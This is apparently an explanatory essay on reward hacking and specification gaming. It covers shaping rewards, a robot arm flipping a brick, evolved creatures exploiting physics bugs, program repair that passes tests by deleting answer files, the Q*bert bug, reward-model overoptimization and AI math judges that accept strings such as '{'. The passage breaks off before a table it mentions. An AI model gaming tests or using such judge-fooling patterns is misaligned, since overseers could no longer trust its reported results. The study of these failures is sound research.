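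Extra rewards like these, which guide a learner toward a goal it would rarely reach by chance, are called shaping rewards. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to a line of four positions with the goal at the end. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If each move toward the goal that doesn't reach it also earns a shaping reward of 3, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain a point by moving forward and back, and can repeat this forever.

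Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. Going back and forth takes more than 200 moves to earn that much, but a learner doesn't need to be far-sighted to find the exploit, because training compares attempts with one another and an early attempt may never reach the goal. In the middle of the line, a bicycle that moves forward or back at random averages +0.5 points per move, compared with −1 without the shaping reward. Aimless riding therefore earns points from the start, long before it could earn more than the intended solution. A random rider would soon stumble on the goal in a line this short, but might not on an open plain.

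Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe from this problem. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential. For a move from situation s to situation s′, the shaping reward must be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner shrinks each later reward. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every loop therefore adds exactly zero. In Klassen's example the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so moving back costs the 3 points that moving forward earned. One move forward and one back now come to −2, as they did before anyone added the shaping reward.

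The proof also covers γ < 1. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. Adding F changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the best. The identity also holds for policies that aren't optimal, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward of another form may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

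The rule would have fixed the bicycle's reward, for instance with Φ set to minus the distance to the goal. The boat is harder because its entire reward was the points for targets, so a designer would first have to write a reward for finishing that a shaping term could leave intact. The targets could then count toward the potential, but only if Φ fell again whenever a target reappeared, so that a lap of the lagoon would add nothing.

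All this concerns the best policy under a reward, but training may not reach it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for reinforcement learners that keep running estimates of Q, adding a potential-based shaping reward produces the same updates as adding Φ to the initial estimates. Shaping of this form therefore changes where learning starts but not which policy is best. Still, most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*.

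### The flipped brick

At DeepMind, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, as described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The policy set the speeds of nine joints 20 times a second, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces one, so they added rewards for parts of the task. In the published version, the arm receives 0.125 when its fingers are around the first brick, 0.25 once that brick is at least 3 centimeters above the table, and 1.00 once the bricks are stacked. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

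One version of the grasping reward tried during design measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over. The reward was a fixed amount for passing a height threshold, so lifting the brick further earned nothing more from it. Krakovna and colleagues instead describe the reward as the height of the red brick's bottom face. On that description, training seems to have stopped at a nearby exploit and missed a better one a little farther on, since putting the upturned brick on top of the blue one would have raised its bottom face higher still.

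Flipping the brick still scored far below the maximum. At 0.25 per step, an upturned brick earns at most 37.5 points per attempt, while policies that reliably stack the bricks average more than 100. The fullest version of the reward also gives up to 0.5 per step for bringing a grasped brick close to the stacking site. Even if an upturned brick had counted as grasped, that would have come to at most 75. Popov and colleagues do not state which values applied when the arm learned to flip the brick, so these figures are only a guide. If they are roughly right, the highest-scoring behavior known for this reward was the stacking its designers wanted, and the exploit was easier but scored less.

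Nobody reported how often an untrained arm turns a brick over. When Popov and colleagues trained grasping as a separate task, with a reward only for success, their fastest setting produced its first successful policies after about 2,000 attempts. Random movement must therefore lift the brick occasionally. Knocking a brick over seems easier than closing three fingers around it and lifting, so an untrained arm's chance of flipping it was probably not tiny.

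In another failure from the same project, the intended solution lay beyond a dip in the score. The arm would pick up the brick but not stack it, because it stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. With the published values, an arm that holds the brick beside the stacking site receives close to 0.5 per step. Letting go increases the expected reward only if the brick lands properly about half the time, and early in training it mostly won't.

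Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the extra rewards. They started each attempt somewhere along a successful trajectory from a trained policy, for example with the brick in the gripper and near its destination. From these starts, all the training runs learned the task within a million steps with a reward only for the finished stack. The maximum possible reward was the same as in the runs that had learned nothing.

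### Sudden shifts as models grow

Single examples such as the boat, the bicycle and the arm can't show how exploits change as the search gets stronger. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to study this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes. For each proxy, they trained separate policies on networks whose number of weights varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

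| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
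| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Minimizes health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

So four of the nine flawed proxies did no harm as networks grew. In four others, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, and Pan and colleagues called these drops phase transitions. The clearest example is the blocked on-ramp, which Laidlaw and colleagues also studied. Under the average-speed proxy, smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

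Pan and colleagues took these shifts as a warning that extrapolating from visible trends will miss some reward hacking. That seems right for monitoring, but it doesn't mean the exploits were far from ordinary behavior. Each point on their plots is a different network, trained from scratch, so no policy moved from merging to blocking at the critical size. If training tends to end in one of two behaviors, and network size gradually changes which one is more likely, the outcome will flip at some size whether the behaviors are similar or not.

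The behaviors look fairly close to ordinary ones. Stopping a car on a ramp only takes braking, and even a tiny network can output a constant brake command. In the epidemic simulation, the policy could only tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. Larger networks tightened them sooner. This kept both hospital load and the average level of restrictions low, but it was politically damaging because the public saw rules before it saw much illness. The larger networks took the same actions as the smaller ones, but at different times, and some people would call the result good policy.

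In the insulin case, the true reward worsened without a sudden shift as the networks grew. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk further but used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues measured the true reward by the patient's costs, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. A visit therefore cost as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

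Riverraid had the strangest exploit of the four simulations. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks mostly flew better and also earned more true reward. Some policies, however, triggered a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned a high proxy score. Pan and colleagues don't report how many policies did this or how the policies found the bug.

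Two further tests varied how finely the traffic policy could control acceleration and how much testing the epidemic policy could see. Finer control and better information lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so it is hard to describe the lower true reward as the result of a climb toward an extreme. The policies had moved among behaviors with similar proxy rewards, some of which were worse for people.

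Pan and colleagues also came close to measuring behavioral difference when they compared a trusted policy's choice of actions with those of other policies in the same situations. The trusted policy was usually a smaller network with acceptable results. The average distance from it was about as good as guessing at identifying harmful policies. By one measure, it ranked a harmful policy above an acceptable one 53% of the time on the ramp task and 45% on the epidemic task, where guessing gives 50%. The spread between the largest and smallest differences within a run did better, at 71% and 88%. Harmful policies may therefore differ from acceptable ones more at a few moments than they do on average. The samples were small, with 23 policies for the ramp and 13 for the epidemic.

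They varied training time only in Riverraid, using the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but later optimization shifts probability toward worse outputs that score well. Neither paper establishes whether the decline comes from a sudden, large change in behavior or from a small change that training makes quickly.

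A jump in a training curve also wouldn't show whether an exploit was far from the policy's ordinary behavior. Suppose an exploit starts at 0.09% of attempts and every training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. It would make up about 1% of attempts after 25 steps, 10% after 50 and 93% after 100. On a plot of several thousand steps, this would look like a sudden change of strategy, even though every step multiplied the odds by the same amount and the policy used the exploit from the beginning. To distinguish this from a real leap, researchers have to count the exploit from the first step, while it is still too rare to affect the average reward.

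Pan and colleagues saved two policies from each run, one from the first 1% of training and one from when the proxy reward peaked, to check how well the proxy and true rewards correlated across attempts. The correlation was lower in the trained policies but still high in most cases, so the true reward often fell even when the proxy correlated well with it at both points. Of the cases they checked, only the ramp task had a negative correlation. That task's proxy looks sound under ordinary human driving, so whether it seemed a reasonable reward depended on whose driving was used to check it.

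## Evolved creatures, evolved programs and the Q*bert bug

An evolutionary run usually starts with a population of random designs rather than a single policy, so the nearest thing to ordinary behavior is whatever those designs do. Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures, among the best-known products of digital evolution, show how a run proceeds. Each creature was a body of jointed blocks with a small network driving the joints, and one set of genetic instructions determined both. The population was typically 300. The program simulated each creature for about ten seconds, scored it and kept the top 60. Those 60 then produced 240 offspring, with higher scorers producing more.

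About 40% of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent. Another 30% came from crossover, in which the program copied instructions from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. The program made the rest by grafting part of one parent onto the other. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 creatures.

Because this procedure uses scores rather than gradients, it works even where a tiny change in the instructions changes the score abruptly. It can also make large changes in a single step that a policy-gradient step could hardly match. One number in Sims's instructions set how many times a body part repeats, and a single mutation to that number could add a whole segment with its own muscles and control circuits. Grafting could give a creature another creature's tail in one generation.

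Even so, evolution mostly keeps what improves the score step by step. Sims made small numerical mutations more likely than drastic ones, and his program discarded four fifths of every generation. A change that sharply lowered a creature's score would usually vanish at once, even if it was halfway to something much better. Lehman and colleagues describe an exception in Avida, a system where small programs copy themselves and compete. About half the populations evolved a function that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. In several cases, some of the mutations leading to it were harmful, and two halved the program's fitness. A program that copies itself half as fast still leaves some offspring, but a creature with half its neighbors' score probably wouldn't under a cutoff like Sims's.

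### Creatures that fell over

Sims first scored his land creatures by their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or crawl like snakes. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

When a uniform pole of height h topples, its center moves sideways by h/2, which is an average speed of h/20 over ten seconds. The score therefore rises in proportion to height. This exploit seems to have been unusually easy to reach, because any extra height raised the score and random piles of blocks presumably toppled from the first generation onward.

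Falling may not have scored close to the maximum. A fall ends quickly, while a walking creature gains ground for the full ten seconds, so a good walker might have scored more. Lehman and colleagues give no scores for either. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature collapse before the clock started.

Peter Krcah later also had trouble evolving creatures to jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then scored creatures by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some evolved a long thin pole with a few heavy blocks on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times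 better.

The exploit here clearly beat the legitimate solutions that the search had found, unlike the Lego arm's flipped brick. Evolution also seems to have been able to reach it gradually, because a short creature that tips onto its head raises its foot a little and a longer one raises it more. But Krcah's tower appeared only occasionally, and nobody reported how many runs produced the pole or how long the pole could have become.

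### Errors in the physics

Sims's swimmers found a different source of speed. His first simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each time step. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency ω, a step of length Δt multiplies its energy by

1 + (ωΔt)².

Over 100 steps, the error adds 1% to the energy if ωΔt is 0.01 and about 170% if it is 0.1. It was therefore negligible for ordinary swimming but large for very fast movement, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and shoot through the water. The exact figures would differ for a part that muscles drive through water, but faster twitching should still have added more energy, so evolution could have reached the exploit gradually, starting from a slight twitch of a fin.

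The same simulator had a bug in its collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body met in a certain way. This looks more like an all-or-nothing discovery, since a near miss would presumably have earned nothing. It is unknown how often a random creature knocked its own corners together.

Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited a shortcut in their simulator, which saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The creatures shrank to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that their undersides sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the creatures vibrated quickly across the floor. Each lost cell lengthened the time step, so this exploit could also have developed gradually, although Lehman and colleagues report only the result.

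In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier with low stress on the plane, cable and pilot. Some controllers called for a force so large that the number no longer fit in memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress and gave a perfect score. Large forces that still fit in memory scored worse, so a controller that gradually increased its force would have scored worse before reaching the exploit.

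This is unusual because a search that started from gentle braking and gradually increased the force would have scored worse and worse until the number overflowed. If the force was a 16-bit number, for example, which can run from 0 to 65,535, a force of 65,000 would count as a catastrophe, while 65,536 would come out as 0 and count as a flawless landing. Yet Feldt had expected the search to take many generations, and suspiciously good solutions appeared almost immediately. The most likely explanation is that some of the first random controllers already produced forces large enough to overflow, so the search didn't have to pass through the low-scoring range.

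### A winning move very far away

The final project in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a network evolved with SANE, a method capable of learning honest play. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen used SANE to evolve networks that beat a simple Go program on a small board within a few hundred generations, with no built-in knowledge of the game. The tic-tac-toe network instead came to open with a move extremely far from the other pieces. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

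The network's output units were exponential, so its moves could cover a wide range of coordinates. An input of 5 to such a unit gives an output of about 148, and an input of 10 gives about 22,000. A square board that wide has nearly 500 million squares, far too many for a student's computer in 1997. Doubling one input can thus turn an odd move into one that causes a crash. The exploit may have required only a small change to the network's weights, even though it looks nothing like normal play.

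A move 148 squares away probably crashed nobody and wasted a turn. That would have hurt a good player's chances, but it would have made little difference to an early network that lost most of its games anyway. A forfeit counts as a win, so crashing an opponent earned the same maximum score for a game as beating it honestly. Risto Miikkulainen, who taught the class, co-wrote the account in Lehman and colleagues' collection. The account states that the exploit led to "a lot of wins" but doesn't give a number or identify the opponents the network faced while it was evolving.

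### Programs that passed by doing nothing

GenProg repairs buggy software by breeding patches, and it scores each patched program by the tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), by one of GenProg's creators, lists several patches that passed without doing what anyone wanted. One web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. Given five tests of normal use, GenProg fixed the hole by removing the server's ability to handle POST requests. Adding a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked that the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list.

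These exploits passed every test and so reached the highest available score, as did a proper repair. The exploits were probably easier to find. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that GenProg's repairs usually consist of one- or two-line edits. Deleting the code that handles a request, or the line that fills a list, is about as short as an edit can be.

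*Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) tests a version of evolutionary program repair that edits assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. It was run 100 times on each of seven programs, with 40 variants per generation and at most ten generations. It succeeded in 238 of the 700 runs. Each success took a single operation: 99 were swaps of two instructions, 78 were deletions, 61 were insertions, and none were crossovers. Successful runs needed about 25 evaluations on average, fewer than the 40 variants in one generation.

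The system mostly sampled single edits to the original program, which is hardly evolution in the usual sense. It could find anything that one edit could do. These successes show how short the search was, but they aren't a count of exploits, because Schulte and colleagues left a careful evaluation of the repairs' quality to later work.

A randomly damaged program is also likely to crash, hang or print nothing. According to Le Goues and colleagues, about 30% of random edits to source code do no harm, so most do. A test that accepts empty output or a crash therefore accepts some of the most ordinary behavior in the population. When GenProg was applied to the programming language PHP, its test wrapper misread an exit code and counted a crash as a pass, so GenProg produced a program that always crashed. Weimer advises checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always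 crashes could pass any given test.

In the most famous GenProg exploit, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. According to Lehman and colleagues, one program had deleted the answer files, and the comparison then gave full marks to it and every other program. Weimer's version adds that the program output nothing. If an empty output was necessary, the program had to both delete the files and output nothing for the exploit to work.

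The sudden wave of perfect scores came from one program deleting files. The other programs benefited without changing, so the population as a whole had not made a great leap. Deleting files seems remote from repairing a bug, but Schulte and colleagues' system, which Lehman and colleagues cite for the story, only copied, moved and deleted existing instructions. The means of deleting a file must have come from instructions already in the program, even if they had never run in that order. It isn't known whether deleting one of several files had raised the score before the perfect scores appeared, or how many runs ended this way.

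### The Q*bert bug

In the Atari version of Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their color and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games to test whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could compete with newer methods.

Their network had about 1.7 million weights, which started at random values. At each update, the program made 798 noisy copies of the network and ran each copy through one game. It then ranked the copies by score and moved the original toward a weighted average of the top 50. The copy in place i received a weight proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i), so the best copy counted for about 8.2% of the update and the fiftieth for 0.02%.

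Unlike an algorithm that keeps its best individuals, this one used only the copies' ranks and discarded every copy after each update. A copy that happened to score a million points would count for 8.2% of one update, the same as a copy that won its round by a single point. An exploit therefore had to keep turning up among the noisy copies to stay in the policy.

The table gives the average scores of three runs of this strategy and three runs of a competing one from OpenAI, which uses noisy copies to estimate a gradient. Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted the runs by score separately at each time point, so the best run after one hour may not be the best after five.

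| Strategy | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's gradient-like strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

The average of 263,242 comes from the bug. The policy first completed the opening level normally, then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game stayed on that level, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching up to nearly a million by the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was about 24,000, and the game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times.

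The policy couldn't do this reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network in 30 games that differed only in how long it sat idle at the start, and it scored low in 22 of them. Eight games of about 980,000 points and 22 of a few thousand give almost exactly the average in the table, so evidently only one of the three runs had learned the exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried other settings but don't say how many of those runs found the bug.

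None of OpenAI's three runs found the bug, but this is weak evidence that the gradient-like strategy couldn't find it. If each run had a one in three chance of finding the bug, all three would miss it about 30% of the time.

Finding the bug depended on ordinary play, because the policy had to complete the first level and earned points for each step toward doing so. The last step seems to have lacked this guidance. Lehman and colleagues say that the bug requires completing the level in a specific sequence, and nobody has described any reward for getting that sequence nearly right. Once the bug had started, almost any jumping earned points. The search thus learned to play well enough to reach the bug and then triggered it by chance, probably many times before the average network could repeat it.

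After that, selection would have strongly favored copies that triggered the bug. If the noisy copies triggered it as often as the final network did, about 210 of the 798 would have done so in each round, and they would have filled all 50 top places. A longer run might well have made the exploit more reliable. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report when it first appeared, so its probability in the earlier policy is unknown.

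People had played Q*bert for decades without reporting the bug found in the Atari version. This is some evidence that the bug was far from human play, but it is weaker because those decades include play on the arcade version, which may not have the bug. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, told the BBC that the behavior "certainly doesn't look right", but he also doubted that the arcade version would do the same (BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_).

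Another policy in the same experiments found a much simpler exploit. It collected some points, stopped progressing through the level, and waited for an enemy to come close. Then it jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the policy lost a life but earned enough points to gain a new one, so it could repeat the jump over and over. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, say instead that the game didn't count the jump as a lost life.

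On either account, this exploit was close to ordinary behavior. Jumping off the pyramid is an easy mistake for a beginner, and sooner or later an enemy will be next to the player when it happens. The player scores the first time and again with each repetition. The run that averaged 16,673 points, with a spread of only 6, would fit a player repeating this until time runs out, though the paper doesn't connect the two.

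### Which optima were truly distant

Two design searches produced more literally extreme results than any of the games did. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved lens systems that beat the best designs from an earlier, non-evolutionary search by a factor of two. One of their lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The objective didn't limit thickness, so this is the kind of failure Russell described.

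William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another arrangement that had an excellent score but broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

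The carbon atoms are the strongest case here of an extreme optimum. The distance between them went to zero, the lowest possible value, and the search found another extreme as soon as the physicists ruled that one out. But there was no ordinary behavior to measure these results against, because the search compared finished arrangements and could start from any arrangement the program could generate. The search could have reached zero gradually if the model's energy kept falling as atoms came together, but it would have had to jump past a barrier if the model made close atoms repel each other strongly. Lehman and colleagues don't say which applied. The lens could also have thickened gradually.

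Among policies that had to learn their behavior, the Q*bert bug is the best documented example of a distant optimum. It scored about 40 times the previous record, it had no known partial version, and the scores from the three runs show how unevenly the search found it. Feldt's braking exploit lay beyond a valley of worse scores, but the search found it almost immediately, so its starting probability must have been fairly high. The deleted answer files would be a stronger competing example if anyone had recorded how many edits the deletion took.

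Even the Q*bert bug doesn't suggest that this kind of search regularly finds behavior far from a policy's ordinary play. In most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs on another game, Seaquest, the policy settled on diving to the bottom of the sea and shooting left and right. This scored far better than random play, but the policy soon ran out of oxygen because it never learned to surface for air, which would have let it keep playing.

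## Reward models and AI judges

The scores for Seaquest, the Lego arm and the virtual creatures all came from hand-written rules. Nobody can write such a rule to score how helpful an answer is, so developers often train language models to maximize scores from another neural network.

A learned reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. It learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The trained network can then score millions of answers that no person has read. An AI judge is a language model with written instructions to grade answers, for instance by comparing them with a reference solution or a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

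Reward models and AI judges both have unintended flaws. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives two examples of how policies game a reward model. They write long, confident answers that aren't more helpful, or they repeat rare text that scores well because of quirks in the reward model's training. The long answers are close to how a chatbot already writes, while the repeated text is not.

### True quality against distance

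Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Checking the true reward at every stage of optimization would have taken far too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human labelers and called its score the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a GPT-3 policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

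They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the gain in gold reward, these curves fitted best:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. On both curves the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Since d² is the KL divergence, the best-of-n curve equals α√KL − β·KL, so the benefit grows with the square root of the divergence and the damage grows in proportion to it. The gold reward on this curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. On the reinforcement-learning curve, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 (e²) times the peak's divergence.

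Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is rougher, and it can't be right near zero nats, where its slope is infinite.

These averages fall smoothly, with no sudden drop like the ones Pan and colleagues found, but results for individual prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picked a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored this at 0.55, above the correct answer, so it isn't a very good judge of riddles either. The wrong answers are ordinary mistakes for a weak language model,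 and best-of-n could only choose among answers that the starting policy had already written.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same change in gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward add divergence without adding exploitation, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a lot. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

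"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. If stronger policies found more distant exploits, the larger one should have overoptimized more. The similar results are evidence against a simple link between capability and exploitation, but they are limited to two sizes of an old model.

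Gao and colleagues expected the main cause of the fall in gold reward to be answers unlike those the reward model had trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Picking high proxy scores would partly mean picking lucky noise, but the gold reward would still rise with the proxy. If the noise varied as much as the gold reward, half of every proxy gain would be a gain in gold reward.

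This part of their account comes closest to edge instantiation, but they offer it as an interpretation and didn't measure how unusual the bad answers were. The unlimited loss that their formulas predict at very large distances is an extrapolation.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The measure of true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length can't fully explain it.

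Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they had no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

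σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the fact that a policy which moves K nats can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the older curves. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of k normal draws lies only about σ√(2 ln k) above the average.

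So moving farther than about ln(pM) nats gains nothing, and more data extends the useful distance very slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This 500-fold increase raises √ln M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √ln M fitted the best gold reward only slightly better than ln M did (R² = 0.992 versus 0.990). The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The researchers tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train any policies.

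Their proof also helps explain why the gold reward falls. For the lower bound, they use an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Further optimization against this proxy may be useless, but it never lowers the expected true reward. The gold reward therefore falls only if the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to answers about which there is little evidence.

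### Whether hacked answers form a separate cluster

If hacked answers are far from ordinary ones, they might form a separate group inside a reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for such a group in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, and its training penalizes any information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. Using fifteen datasets, they compared answers from four language models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labeled the hacked answers by signs such as excessive caution, missing the point of the question, and wordiness or repetition.

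Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the hacked answers lay well outside the cloud of ordinary ones in InfoRM's compressed space, while the trained policies' other answers stayed inside it. This measure divides the shift in each direction by how much ordinary answers typically vary in that direction, so a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 where they vary by 0.1, but as only 0.1 where they vary by 5. With plain Euclidean distance, the hacked and ordinary answers overlapped heavily, and the angle between answers did not separate them either.

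The separation also depended on the reward model. In a standard reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons, the outliers were not reliably hacked answers. Miao and colleagues conclude that the clean separation is specific to InfoRM's space. It is therefore weak evidence that the exploits were far from ordinary behavior in any general sense. InfoRM keeps mainly the features that matter to people's preferences, so an overcautious or rambling answer can stand out there even if its wording is ordinary. This can happen with a needless refusal, because a chatbot trained to be harmless already produces refusals.

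### Fourteen loopholes and seven judges

Some AI judges will mark a math answer as correct when it consists only of "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues asked which of these flaws a policy would find. They collected 14 patterns, including random characters, a fake system message, the word "True", and the sentence "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." They tested one example of each pattern on seven judges with 471 math problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

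The acceptance rates varied widely. One judge, xVerify, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of the problems. A much larger one, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted "{" on 85% of them and almost no other pattern. A judge could be accurate on normal answers and still accept these patterns. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from (98% against 93%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model.

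The policy was a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers it produced by itself matched any of the 14 patterns. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one match every 36 steps.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the policy. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct solutions, and replaced some of these with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This separated how often the policy used a pattern from how often a judge accepted it.

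They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs. Four judges had six runs each, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three judges had three runs each, all on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls that used a policy with no planted examples. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

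In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Exposure is a pattern's starting probability times its acceptance rate, multiplied here by the 256 answers per step. The first pattern exploited had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest starting probability in only 2. The control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

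Lyu and colleagues tested the idea more sharply in six further runs, each with only two planted patterns. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the other was more often accepted, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

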